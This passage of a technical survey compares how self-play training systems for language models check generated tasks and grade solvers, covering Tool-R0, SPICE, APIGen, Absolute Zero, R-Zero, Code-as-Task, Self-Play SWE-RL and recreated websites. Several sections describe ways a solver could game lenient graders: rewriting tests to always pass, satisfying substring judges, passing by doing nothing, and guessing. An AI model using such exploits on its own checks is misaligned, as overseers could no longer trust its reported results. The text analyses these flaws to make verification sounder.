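In Tool-R0, the program that grades the solver already tolerates some differences in formatting, but the grounding check, as published, does not. The grader treats two values as equal if they match after it removes differences in whitespace and converts numeric strings to numbers, so "4" equals 4.0. It compares long strings of digits as text. Otherwise, the booking numbers 12345678901234567 and 12345678901234568 would count as equal, because both convert to the same standard floating-point number.

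Every added conversion creates new ways to match by accident. If "one" counts as 1, then "one of my friends recommended Lucia's" supports a party size of 1. If "second" counts as 2, then "wait a second" supports a value of 2. Conversion also doesn't catch swapped cities, wrong tools or missing conditions. Typed matching is better where users write naturally, but it mainly fixes false failures.

### Taking answers from a source document

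Another option is to take the answer from a text that the solver cannot see. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one model is both generator and solver. As generator, it reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 web documents, half of them mathematical, and writes a question with a gold answer taken from the passage. As solver, it sees only the question. The question can be multiple-choice or require a short answer of a specified type, such as an integer, a mathematical expression or a string of at most three words. A program then compares the solver's answer with the gold answer, counting equivalent mathematical expressions as matches.

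The motive is similar to that of value grounding. SPICE argues that models trained on their own unverified questions and answers amplify their factual errors, and cites R-Zero, in which label accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. But SPICE hides the source document from the solver, which must therefore know or derive the answer, whereas in Tool-R0 the solver can copy each value from the question.

The questions can still start out as simple retrieval. From a passage about the solar system, the generator at training step 50 asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage gives as 3,475 km. At step 480 it used the same passage to invent a planet whose moon has that diameter, orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star as wide as the Sun, and asked how far away the star is. The solver has to set up a proportion:

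distance = 1,391,000 × 374,000 / 3,475 ≈ 149.7 million km.

The closest option is the gold answer, 149.6 million km, which appears in the passage as the Earth's distance from the Sun.

This example also shows that a citation may not support the whole answer. The passage supports 149.6 million km as a fact about the Earth, but the generator itself inferred that the figure applies to the invented planet. If the generator had put the moon at 200,000 km and kept the same gold answer, the number would still be in the passage, but the right answer would be about 80 million km. A program that only looked for the quotation would accept both versions.

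SPICE doesn't seem to make even that search. The generator's prompt for free-form questions includes an instruction to use several verbatim quotations from the document, but a task counts as valid if it has the right format and parses. Liu and colleagues don't describe a program that compares the quotations with the document. Such a comparison would take very little compute and would at least catch invented quotations.

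In an experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, the solver averaged 43.9% with the documents and 40.7% without them. More accurate answers may explain part of that gain, but the documents also bring in a much wider range of topics, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Tool-use tasks could use quotations without the hidden document. For each argument, the generator would also output the words in the question that support it. A program would check that those words appear in the question and convert to the argument's value. "Two passengers" would support 2, while "first week of July 2023" would not support 2023-06-01. Converting only the cited words is easier than searching the whole question for candidates, and it produces fewer accidental matches. If the generator cites "12 May" for a party of 12, the program can detect that the phrase is a date. A generator trained on this check might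 learn to cite only "12", so the program would also have to check the neighbouring words.

### APIGen's staged checks

Two years before Tool-R0, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, had built a stricter pipeline for similar data. It isn't self-play, since the models that write the tasks receive no training from the checks. The pipeline draws its tools from a library of 3,673 working ones, of which 3,539 are web services and 134 are Python functions. A language model gets a few of these tools, together with example tasks, and writes a request and the calls that answer it. The task must then pass three stages:

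1. The format stage requires JSON with the right fields. It also discards any call to a function that is not among the given tools, and any call with an argument that its function doesn't have.
2. The execution stage runs the calls and discards those that produce an error, such as a wrong type, a missing argument or a timeout.
3. The semantic stage gives the request, the available functions and the results to another language model. This model judges whether the calls suit the request, whether there are the right number of them and whether the results are relevant.

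APIGen removes a task that fails any stage, however well it does in the others. Its format stage is also stricter than Tool-R0's validity reward, because it catches invented arguments and the tools come from outside, so the generator cannot add one to suit its call. APIGen does not require argument values to appear verbatim in the request. It leaves checking them to the last two stages, which can accept 2 when the request says "two". The semantic judge can also check whether the calls cover everything in the request, and Liu and colleagues mention results that cover only one part of a multi-part request as a typical reason for rejection.

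The pipeline's counts give an idea of how many bad tasks remain after the checks that use less compute. Liu and colleagues aimed for 40,000 tasks from each of four models. The percentages below are calculated from the number of tasks each stage rejected.

| Model that wrote the tasks | Passed the format stage but failed to run | Ran but failed the semantic stage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 8.6% | 6.0% |
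| Mixtral-8x22B | 13.2% | 20.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 43.4% | 31.8% |

For the two weakest models, about a third of the tasks that named real functions and arguments and ran without an error still didn't do what the user had asked, according to the judge. All four models are far larger than Tool-R0's 1.5-billion-parameter generator. The numbers don't transfer directly, because Tool-R0 trains its generator and APIGen requires calls to real services, which can fail for unrelated reasons. A check for required parameters would also have caught some of the execution failures earlier. Even so, the last column suggests that a small generator can get names and parameters right and still write many wrong gold calls.

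Stricter checks did not lead to a better solver in the one comparison available. Acikgoz and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on APIGen's 60,000 published tasks, and it averaged 43.60%, against 47.84% for Tool-R0. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the checks, because the model trained on APIGen's data had supervised training on fixed answers, while Tool-R0 used reinforcement learning on tasks adapted to the solver. The model trained on APIGen's data did better on three of the five benchmarks, including SNIPS, where it scored 23.85% against 20.86%. APIGen deliberately prompts for some ambiguous and misspelled requests, which a verbatim rule would discourage, but a three-point gap on one benchmark is too small to attribute to that difference alone.

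## Getting the correct answer by running code

Tool-R0's consistency checks can show that a gold call fits the menu and the wording of the question, but not that it is the right call. To check that, a program has to get the answer without relying on the generator's own answer, usually by running code. However, papers use the term "execution-based" loosely, and some of the systems they describe this way don't run any code from the task.

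### Three meanings of "execution-based"

The restaurant example shows the difference.

| Method | What runs | When the solver succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing calls | Only the comparison program | Its call has the same tool name and arguments as the stored gold call. |
| Running a program to get the answer | A program that adds up the guests in Ana's bookings | Its answer equals the number that the program returned. |
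| Testing the final state | The solver's calls, then a test | The reservation database now has a table for 4 at Lucia's on 12 May at 19:00. |

Comparing the solver's call with the gold call doesn't require working software, but if the gold call is wrong, the solver is graded against a wrong answer. Testing the final state accepts any sequence of calls that reaches the goal, such as booking for 3 and then changing the number to 4, but it requires a working booking system and a correct test.

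Tool-R0 compares calls, because its generator only describes the tools and none of them can run. Acikgoz and colleagues write that their JSON format enables "execution-based feedback", but the solver's accuracy reward for a task with one gold call is

r_acc = (0.2 · s_name + 0.3 · s_key + 0.5 · s_val) / (1 + 0.25 · e),

where s_name is 1 if the tool names match, s_key measures the overlap between the argument names, s_val is the share of shared arguments whose values match, and e is the number of surplus calls. A booking with one wrong value out of four scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.375 = 0.875. If the solver adds a needless call to `cancel_booking`, the score drops to 0.875/1.25 = 0.70. In a live system, that extra call could have cancelled somebody's dinner.

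Acikgoz and colleagues test the solver on five benchmarks, which also compare the structure of calls. If the generator wrote a working Python function for each tool, running the gold call could expose some wrong types and missing arguments. The call that books the flight on 1 June would still run, because a booking function would accept that date.

### How Absolute Zero builds a task

In the system that Zhao and colleagues built, one model is both generator and solver, and every task is a triplet (p, i, o) of a program, an input and an output, with o = p(i). For most tasks the generator writes only the program and the input. A Python interpreter runs the program and stores whatever comes back as the output. An invented example is a program that adds up one guest's bookings:

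```python
def f(bookings, guest):
    total = 0
    for name, size in bookings:
        if name == guest:
            total += size
    return total
```

Python returns 7 for the input `[("Ana", 4), ("Ben", 2), ("Ana", 3)], "Ana"`. The stored output would be 7 even if the generator had predicted 9, so the generator's arithmetic errors can't make the answer wrong.

Three types of task hide different parts of the triplet:

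- **Deduction** hides the output. The solver sees the program and the input and must predict 7.
- **Abduction** hides the input. The solver sees the program and the 7, and must find an input that produces it. The grader runs the program on the solver's input, so `[("Zoe", 7)], "Zoe"` is as good as the original.
- **Induction** hides the program. The solver sees some inputs with their outputs and a short message, and must write a program that also works on inputs it hasn't seen.

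For an induction task, the generator receives a program from an earlier task and writes ten new inputs and a message. Python runs the program on these inputs to compute the ten outputs. The solver sees five of the input-output pairs, and the other five are used to test its program, so a program that merely lists the visible answers fails.

In one induction task that Zhao and colleagues print, a program replaces the digits 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 2, 3, 1, 0 and 4 and adds up the results. The visible pairs are [0] → 2, [1, 2, 3] → 4, [4, 1] → 7, [2, 1, 0] → 6 and [3, 0, 2, 4] → 7. If the solver guesses that the program gives each digit a fixed value and adds the values, it has five equations with five unknowns, and their only solution is the right one. The message contains no hint of this rule, only the fact that the function turns a list of integers into a single integer. Zhao and colleagues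 place no constraints on the message, so a useless or false one would go undetected.

The process can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged. Before training, the model writes an initial stock of valid tasks. During training, each prompt for a new deduction or abduction task includes a few tasks from the stock and an instruction to write something different. Every valid task joins the stock, even if it receives no reward for difficulty, which is scored separately. Invalid tasks are left out, and the generator receives a penalty of −1 for each.

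### One program through the checks

The bookings program has to pass three checks before it becomes a task.

1. **It runs.** Python calls the function on the proposed input, and the function must return something without an error. It returns 7 and passes. A program that divided by zero would fail.
2. **It is safe.** The program must not use anything from a list of banned modules, such as `subprocess`, which can start other programs. The bookings program imports nothing and passes.
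3. **It gives the same output again.** Python calls the function a second time and compares the results. Both are 7, so the task is valid.

The safety check is useful only if it comes before the first run, although Zhao and colleagues put it second. Their list of forbidden names is also short. It includes `os.path` and `os.environ` but not `os.remove`, which deletes files. Such a list is a weak substitute for isolating the code from the rest of the machine, and Zhao and colleagues recommend a separate execution service for greater safety.

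The third check is there because the gold answer is meaningless if the program can return something else next time. Suppose the generator writes this program instead:

```python
def f(bookings):
    return list({name for name, size in bookings})
```

This program puts the guests' names into a set, which removes duplicates, and turns the set into a list. For the same three bookings, the result may be `['Ana', 'Ben']` or `['Ben', 'Ana']`. The program also passes the check.

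### Why two matching runs do not prove determinism

Zhao and colleagues call a program deterministic if, for every input, it gives the same output each time it runs. To save computation, they run each program only twice, on one input. A nondeterministic program can pass this test if its two outputs match by chance or because of conditions that both runs share, or if its output varies only on other inputs.

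The order of text strings in a Python set depends on a random number that Python normally picks when the interpreter starts. Zhao and colleagues describe the two runs as independent, but their printed code makes both calls in the same session, so the number stays the same and the two lists of guests agree. In a new session the order may be reversed, and a solver that gives the reversed list gets no credit. Returning the set itself would fix this, because Python treats sets with the same members as equal.

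**Floating-point numbers.** Python evaluates 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so a solver that answers 0.3 fails a strict comparison, even though both values display as 0.30 when rounded to two decimals. Results can also change with the software version. `sum([0.1] * 10)` returns 0.9999999999999999 in Python 3.11 but 1.0 in Python 3.12. Running the code twice in one session can't reveal this difference because both runs use the same version.

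Running a program twice and comparing the outputs can miss randomness. If the program returns the result of a fair coin toss, the two runs agree half the time. If it returns its usual answer with probability 0.99 and one other answer otherwise, they agree with probability 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98%. It would take 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the rare answer at least once. The ban on `random` removes the most obvious source of randomness, but Python's `secrets` and `uuid` modules can also produce random values, and neither is on the printed list of banned modules.

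Similarly, a program that returns today's weekday will almost always return the same result when run again a millisecond later, so the ban on `datetime` is more useful than the second run for excluding such programs.

A program may behave well on its original input but not on others. For example, it could sort lists of up to three names but convert longer lists to a set, whose order can vary between runs. Other inputs come up in two types of task. In an abduction task, the solver chooses its own input, and an induction task applies an old program to ten new inputs. Zhao and colleagues write that each new input goes through the full validation, but their pseudocode lists only the syntax check for induction tasks.

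The check also rejects some sound programs. Python's "not a number" value does not equal itself, so a program that always returns it looks non-deterministic. A program that counts its own calls in a global variable also fails because it returns 1 and then 2, even though its first call in every new session would return 1.

A better test would run the program on several inputs and in several new sessions, with different random seeds for set order. It would very likely catch the list of guests, but each session would need a new process. It still wouldn't prove that the program is deterministic, because any fixed number of runs can miss a rare output.

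### What a correct output leaves open

Running a program proves that it gave a particular output for a particular input on the version of Python used. No check in Tool-R0 establishes anything as strong about a gold call. But execution doesn't show that the task is useful, natural, or related to the skill the solver is supposed to learn.

Running a program gives its correct output even when the program doesn't pose the task that the generator described. In an abduction task printed by Zhao and colleagues, the generator described a puzzle that needs "deep algorithmic reasoning", in which a program arranges a jumbled list into a matrix and the solver must recover the list. The program is 40 lines long, including comments, and running it in Python produced the stored output of 16 numbers. However, the code uses only the length of the list, not its elements. The output shows that the list had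 20 elements, so any list of that length is a correct answer, including twenty zeros.

Absolute Zero avoids most mismatches between a question and its answer because the program is the question. In a deduction task, a bug in the program becomes part of what the solver must work out. A question in ordinary language, however, may not match the program attached to it. Suppose the generator asks "How many guests did Ana book for in May?" and attaches the bookings program, which ignores dates. Python would return 7 even if one of Ana's bookings was in June. Running the program would establish what it computes, but a person or another system would still have to judge whether that is what the question asks.

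### Absolute Zero's results

Zhao and colleagues trained several models entirely on tasks of this kind and tested them on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the mean of the programming and mathematics averages.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
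| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The 7B coder model beat the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, which scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems. Llama-3.1-8B gained less and scored below the 20.5 it reached with human data.

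Mathematics scores improved much more than programming scores, although every training task was code. So practice on small, unusual programs can transfer to mathematics, at least for the Qwen models. The size of the transfer is less certain because two of the six mathematics benchmarks have only 30 problems each. On one of them, the 7B coder model rose from 6.7% to 20.0% by solving four more problems.

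In ablations with Qwen2.5-7B, the mix of task types seemed to affect performance. Training on deduction alone gave an overall score of 43.3, deduction and abduction gave 43.8, and all three task types gave 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the generator without training it, the score was 45.4. Training the generator therefore added only 1.4 points, compared with about six in Tool-R0. One possible reason is that Python labels an untrained generator's tasks as reliably as a trained one's, whereas Tool-R0's generator has to learn to write correct gold calls. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the two roles may interfere with each other when one model plays both.

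### Labels by majority vote

Many questions have a definite answer but no program that can be run to find it. For these, *R-Zero* has the solver attempt each mathematics problem the generator writes ten times, and takes the most frequent answer as the gold answer. The generator's prompt also asks for a final answer, but *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out that R-Zero's reward uses the solver's most frequent answer instead.

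R-Zero starts with 8,000 candidate problems and keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten attempts give the most common answer. If five attempts give 12, four give 15 and one gives 9, R-Zero treats 12 as correct. If the right answer is actually 15, the next round of training pushes the solver towards its most common mistake.

Votes tend to be unreliable on the problems that are most useful for training. A unanimous vote is the most likely to be right, but R-Zero discards the problem because the solver has little to learn from it. The problems it keeps have split votes, so their labels are the least certain. Running code avoids this trade-off, because a program that is hard for the solver to follow is no harder for Python to run.

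R-Zero measured the damage by comparing the voted answers with those of a stronger model. The figures below are the percentages of voted answers that matched.

| Solver and reference model | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPT-4o | 79.0 | 69.0 | 63.0 | not reported |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemini | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Gemini | 69.4 | 55.2 | 52.2 | 45.2 |
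| Qwen3-0.6B, Gemini | 70.6 | 53.4 | 50.8 | 44.0 |

Label accuracy clearly declines in every row, but its exact level is uncertain. GPT-4o and Gemini can also be wrong, and the two measurements for the 4B model differ by 14 points at the third iteration. The GPT-4o figures come from 200 problems per iteration, so sampling error alone could shift them by about seven points in either direction. Sharing weights lowered accuracy further, to 32.6% at the third iteration when one 4B model both wrote and solved the problems.

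Chengsong Huang, R-Zero's first author, acknowledged to VentureBeat that the decline is a fundamental problem for this kind of training. But more wrong labels don't always make the solver worse. The 4B model's mathematics average rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three iterations, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. At its peak, more than half of its latest labels were wrong by Gemini's count. The 0.6B model peaked after the first iteration, when about 71% of its labels were correct. R-Zero concludes that label errors are not the only cause of the solver's eventual decline, and suggests that training only on self-written data may also reduce diversity and amplify the model's biases.

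R-Zero outperformed Absolute Zero on mathematics in its own comparison, by 49.9 to 46.4 with the 4B model and by 53.7 to 52.7 with an 8B model. (R-Zero's tables give slightly different averages for the same 4B model.) This is probably because R-Zero's generator writes mathematics problems, while Absolute Zero's writes programs. If so, training on tasks close to the target skill can help more than training on less related tasks, even if the labels are noisy for the former and correct for the latter. But Absolute Zero did better on general reasoning with another model, OctoThinker-3B, by 16.0 to 11.1.

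Later systems have kept the vote and tried to improve other parts of the process. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) pools the answers of several solver variants, which should help to the extent that the variants make different mistakes. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the generator a few human-written examples and mixes human tasks into the solver's training.

Voting across attempts doesn't help with a summary or a story, because no two attempts are the same and there is no single right answer. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gets a checkable answer by having the program set it in advance. Several copies of a model summarise a text, but one of them, the "spy", receives a version with parts missing. The copies then read all the summaries and vote on which copy is the spy. Because the program chose the spy, it can grade each vote exactly.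 As with running code, this exact check covers only part of what matters, since judging the quality of the summaries still depends on the voters.

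## Testing the test when the model writes its own verification function

Running a program determines the correct answer to a task only if the task asks for an output. Returning a skateboard, for example, requires a change in a shop's database, so a program has to grade the attempt by inspecting the database afterwards. Each task needs its own inspection code, called a verification function, and in self-play the generator often writes this code too. A mistake in it can make a valid task impossible to pass, or reward the solver for returning the wrong item.

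### The four parts of Code-as-Task

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, introduced a task format called Code-as-Task, in which the generator must also supply examples that test its verification function. The generator first explores the environment with the solver's tools, for instance by looking up a customer's orders. It then writes an instruction, a verification function, an example solution and three failure cases, which are attempts that should not pass. The task below is adapted from one that Zhou and colleagues print, with an invented solution and invented failure cases:

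```
instruction
I'm Olivia Nguyen (olivia4794@example.com). Please return the
skateboard from order #W112 and refund my PayPal account.

verification function
def evaluate():
    order = get_order_details("#W112")
    return (order["return_items"][0] == "6843647669" and
            order["return_payment_method_id"] == "paypal_77")

example solution
return_delivered_order_items(order_id="#W112",
    item_ids=["6843647669"], payment_method_id="paypal_77")

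failure cases
1. The same call with the item number of a helmet.
2. The same call with a credit card instead of PayPal.
3. A call that exchanges the skateboard instead of returning it.
```

An automatic checker admits the task only if all the code runs, the solution passes the function and every failure case fails it. Otherwise the generator gets the error message and can revise the task. Each requirement removes a different kind of bad task:

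| Requirement | Bad version that it removes | Bad version that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The function runs. | The function has a syntax error. | The function looks up an order that doesn't exist. |
| The solution passes. | No solution can pass, because the order doesn't exist. | The function accepts the return of any item. |
| The failure cases fail. | The function accepts the helmet. | The instruction leaves out who the customer is. |

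The printed function is still too lenient, although Zhou and colleagues present the task as a high-quality example. It checks only the first item on the list of returns, so an attempt that returned both the skateboard and the helmet could pass. None of the three failure cases above returns an extra item, so running them wouldn't reveal this error. Three failure cases test the function on only three wrong attempts, and a model that omits a condition from the function may well omit the matching failure case too.

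The checker also cannot test the instruction, because it only runs code. The function, the solution and the failure cases can be consistent with one another and still not match what the customer asked for.

### What the labelled study found

Zhou and colleagues measured what each part of Code-as-Task contributes by using Llama-3.1-8B to generate tasks for a simulated online shop in four ways. The simplest is an earlier method, Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), in which the generator writes only an instruction, without exploring first, and a language model judges the attempts. The other three add the parts of Code-as-Task one by one.

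| What the generator writes | Tasks that pass the filter | Main fault in the tasks that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only (PAE) | no filter | The request is vague or impossible. |
| Instruction and function | 47.7% | The function demands something impossible. |
| The same, plus a solution | 9.5% | The function accepts wrong actions. |
| The same, plus failure cases | 5.2% | The instruction lacks necessary information. |

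For each variant, Zhou and colleagues took 50 tasks that had passed its filter and collected 50 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. One of the authors read each attempt and put it into one of four categories:

- In a **true positive**, the solver did what the instruction asked and received a reward of 1.
- In a **true negative**, the solver made a mistake on a feasible task and received 0.
- In a **false positive**, the solver received 1 without doing what the instruction asked, for example by returning an order instead of exchanging it.
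- In a **false negative**, the solver received 0 because the task was impossible or ambiguous, or because the function was wrong.

False negatives therefore include attempts that no solver could have completed, which is broader than the usual meaning of the term.

PAE produced many false negatives, and adding only a verification function helped little. In one false negative, the function looked up an order that didn't exist. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks, but it raised the number of false positives. One function checked only that the order's status had changed to "item modified", so it would have passed whatever item the customer received, even though the task called for a glass water bottle. Some functions passed even when the solver did nothing.

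These lenient functions were uncommon at first, but the filter kept them more often than sound ones. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate tasks have functions that accept everything, and the other 90 have sound ones. If a weak model writes a working solution for one in ten of the sound functions, the filter keeps 9 sound tasks and all 10 lenient ones, so the lenient share rises from 10% to 53%. Requiring each function to reject a set of failure cases reverses this effect, because a function that accepts everything also accepts those cases.

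Zhou and colleagues report that failure cases removed all false positives. Finding none in 50 attempts is good evidence that they are uncommon, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% at 95% confidence. The error rate among rewarded attempts matters more for training, because the main experiment trains only on those. If 10 of the 50 attempts had earned the reward, finding no errors among them would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. The study also relies on one person's judgement, so it doesn't measure how often two readers would agree.

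Many false negatives remained even with all four parts, mostly because the instructions were incomplete. In one example, the customer wants to return a smart thermostat and gives its item number and a PayPal account, but no name or email address, so the solver cannot find the customer's account. The solver can ask for the missing details, but the language model playing the customer has only the information in the instruction. If the solver asks for a missing order number, the model is prompted to reply that it doesn't remember.

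Such tasks mostly waste computation, because attempts that earn no reward drop out of the training data. They do more harm when the solver can succeed by guessing, for example which of two recent orders to return, because it then learns to guess instead of asking.

One cause may be an edit that Zhou and colleagues make after the tasks are finished. They remove order numbers from retail instructions so that the solver has to identify the customer before it can find the order. The thermostat instruction contains the phrase "from the order via", which seems to be missing a number. The final task lacks any information that the edit removed by mistake, even if the original was complete.

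Zhou and colleagues leave incomplete instructions as an open problem because detecting them depends on meaning. But a program could catch some of them by tracing where the values in the solution come from. Each value would have to appear in the instruction or in the result of a tool call whose inputs can be traced back to the instruction. For example, the solver can use Olivia's email address to find her account, and then her orders and the skateboard's item number. The thermostat request has no such starting point. This check would extend Tool-R0's value grounding to tasks in which the solver has to look things up.

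### Training results and the loss of variety

After training on its own tasks, Llama-3.1-8B solved 23.5% of benchmark tasks on the first attempt, up from 12.0%. Training on PAE's tasks raised the average only to 12.9%. The experiment used 800 generated tasks and 12,000 attempts, and the generator received no training.

| Environment | What the verification function does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
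| Calculation | Compares the final answer with a stored one | 20.3% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | Compares the final answer with a stored one | 16.2% | 44.9% |
| Retail | Inspects the database | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| Airline | Inspects the database | 2.5% | 4.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the two environments with the simplest verification functions, and web browsing alone accounts for over 60% of it. The evidence for functions that inspect a database is much weaker. The airline benchmark has 50 tasks, and Zhou and colleagues removed 40% of them because a solver could pass by doing nothing. With four attempts at each of the remaining 30 tasks, successes rose from three to five out of 120. The removed tasks also show that tests not written by a language model can be too lenient.

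A second experiment suggests that reliable grading explains much of the advantage over PAE. The 8B model learned from a 70B model's attempts, including the failed ones, so the rewards didn't matter. It scored 32.2% after training on Code-as-Task and 30.1% after training on PAE's tasks. That gap is 2.1 points, compared with 10.6 when the 8B model learned from its own successes.

The filters pass only 5.2% of candidates, so collecting 800 retail tasks takes about 15,400 candidates. They also lengthen task generation, which occupied eight A100 processors for 32 hours in the retail environment, compared with 24 hours for the solver's attempts.

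Filtering can also make the tasks less varied. Zhou and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by the length of its example solution. With the 8B generator, the tasks that passed the filters varied less in solution length than the candidates, while the 70B generator's tasks kept roughly the same spread. This is probably because every extra call gives a weak model another chance to make a mistake. If each call is right with probability 0.6, a one-call solution works 60% of the time and a four-call solution only 13%. Solution length is a crude measure, though, since a return and an exchange can each take one call.

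The number of different tasks mattered in the calculation environment. With 200 tasks, extra attempts at each one improved the solver on its training tasks but made it slightly worse on the benchmark. With 800 tasks, they steadily improved the benchmark results as well.

### Checking generated bugs in real software

Software projects often come with tests that people have written, which gives the generator a much better starting point. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train one model both to break real projects and to repair them. As generator, the model explores a project, finds out how to run its tests, and submits five files:

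- a script that runs the chosen tests
- a list of the test files that the grader will restore before grading
- a parser that turns the test output into a list of passed and failed tests
- a patch, meaning a file of changes, that introduces the bug
- a second patch that deletes or weakens tests so that they no longer reveal the bug

The second patch imitates real bugs, which often survive because no test covers them. Its reverse is also the solver's instruction, because it shows the tests the repaired code must pass.

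Seven checks decide whether the five files form a valid task:

1. **Test files.** Every listed test file must exist in the original project, and the list must include every file that the second patch changes. Otherwise some of the weakened tests would stay weakened during grading.
2. **Parser.** The parser must turn the raw output into a result for each test.
3. **Original code.** The script must run on the original project and produce more than a minimum number of passing tests.
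4. **Size of the bug.** The first patch must change a minimum number of code files.
5. **Effect of the bug.** A minimum number of tests that passed before must now fail.
6. **Weakening.** Some of the failing tests must pass once the second patch has weakened them.
7. **Inverse mutation testing.** Every file that the first patch changes must contribute to the bug.

The original code shows that the tests can pass, as the example solution does in Code-as-Task, and the broken code acts as a failure case. Here, however, people wrote the original code and its tests, so the generator cannot make an impossible task look solvable by writing a lenient test and a matching solution. The generator still writes the script and the parser, and either could contain errors.

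Passing all seven checks doesn't make a bug useful. When Wei and colleagues asked for bugs without further guidance, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. They got better training results by asking it to remove substantial pieces of code or to undo improvements from the project's history.

### Inverse mutation testing with two files

Ordinary mutation testing judges a set of tests by making small changes to working code and counting how many the tests detect. Inverse mutation testing starts from the broken code and restores one file at a time. If restoring a file makes at least one failing test pass, that file contributes to the bug. The whole task fails the check if there is any file whose restoration doesn't make a failing test pass.

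Suppose a booking project has a file `seats.py` that rejects parties too large for a table, and a file `dates.py` that rejects impossible dates. The generator removes both rules.

| State of the code | Test: refuse 9 people at a table for 4 | Test: refuse 31 June |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Passes | Passes |
| Both files broken | Fails | Fails |
| Only `seats.py` restored | Passes | Fails |
| Only `dates.py` restored | Fails | Passes |

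Restoring either file repairs one test, so the task passes. If the generator instead removed only the rule in `seats.py` and renamed a variable in `dates.py` to reach a two-file minimum, restoring `dates.py` would repair nothing, and the check would reject the task. Because the check restores whole files, it would not detect a pointless change within `seats.py`.

The check can also reject good bugs. Suppose the generator breaks both files so badly that no booking works, and the only failing test makes a complete booking, which needs both files. Restoring only one file leaves the test failing, so the check counts neither file as part of the bug, even though the solver would have to repair both. Such bugs are realistic and demanding, since the solver has to account for how two parts of a program depend on each other. A more permissive check could also break one file at a time in the original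 code. In this example, breaking either file alone would make the test fail, so both would count as part of the bug.

### Restoring the tests before grading

To set up a task, a program applies both patches to the original project. It also deletes the project's version history so that the solver can't copy the original code from it. The solver then works on the broken project and submits its own patch.

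Before grading, the program restores every listed test file to its original version. Otherwise, a solver could replace the test for 31 June with one that always passes. The restored test fails unless the solver has repaired the date rule, and the solver succeeds only if all the tests pass.

The protection covers only the files on the list. Many Python projects keep shared test settings in separate files that can change which tests run or how they behave. If such a file is not on the list, the solver's changes to it would survive. It would be safer to restore everything that affects the tests except the code under repair.

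Failed repairs can become new tasks. The program applies the solver's failed patch to the broken project, and the solver has to repair the result in a fresh attempt. The original tests still determine whether the repair succeeds. Wei and colleagues stop after one such round, because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

When the tests serve as the instruction, the solver can read exactly what the grader will test, which avoids the incomplete instructions that remained in Code-as-Task. But a solver that sees every test could write code that works only for those cases. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, but they suggest keeping some tests hidden. They also tried to have the model describe its bugs in ordinary language, as a user would. The descriptions copied the tests, contradicted themselves and converged on the same pattern. The trained solver still improved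 on benchmarks whose bug reports are in ordinary language.

### Validation programs in recreated websites

Graders can rarely access a real website's database, and a solver that practises on a real site could place real orders. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) therefore have a coding agent rebuild each site from screenshots, with its own database and a Python library for querying it. Rebuilding a site and generating its tasks costs $3.60 and takes 83.5 minutes on average. They produced 7,400 tasks for 149 sites.

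For each task, a language model writes an instruction and a validation program that uses the Python library. One instruction asks for the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio, and its monthly rent. The validation program searches the database, sorts the listings by price and returns the first one. The result shows that the database contains an answer, and a rule called a judge uses it to grade the solver's reply. As in Absolute Zero, the stored answer comes from running code, but here the program may not match the wording of the instruction.

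Four graduate students checked a sample of 30 tasks, with two reading each task. They found that 90% of the tasks were possible and 76% of the judges were correct. With so few tasks, the true share of correct judges could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

The most common cause of wrong judges was resetting the database. Some sites filled it with new random data after each reset, so the stored answer no longer matched. The apartment task may be an example, since Chae and colleagues print two different answers for it, Reed-Hill Apartments and The Charles at Bexley. They report that running the validation program again after each reset reliably fixes this.

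Running the program again doesn't help when the judge tests less than the instruction asks. Several of the judges that Chae and colleagues print have this fault:

| Request | Text that the judge requires | Wrong reply that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Find a family-size bag of basmati rice and give its price. | The product's name | The right name with any price |
| Name the most expensive featured product in a games shop and its price. | The product's name | The right name with any price |
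| Give the severity of a drug interaction and the advice. | "minor" | "minor" with dangerous advice |
| Count the cats that are up for adoption. | "2" | "12" |

The last error arises because these judges look for a piece of text anywhere in the reply, and "12" contains "2". The rice task is even easier to exploit, since the solver can pass by repeating the product's name from the request. Failure cases of the kind that Zhou and colleagues require would expose all four judges if the generator included a wrong price, wrong advice or a larger number. These cases would need no extra attempts by the solver, because a program could run each judge on them almost instantly.

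### Having the generator carry out its own task

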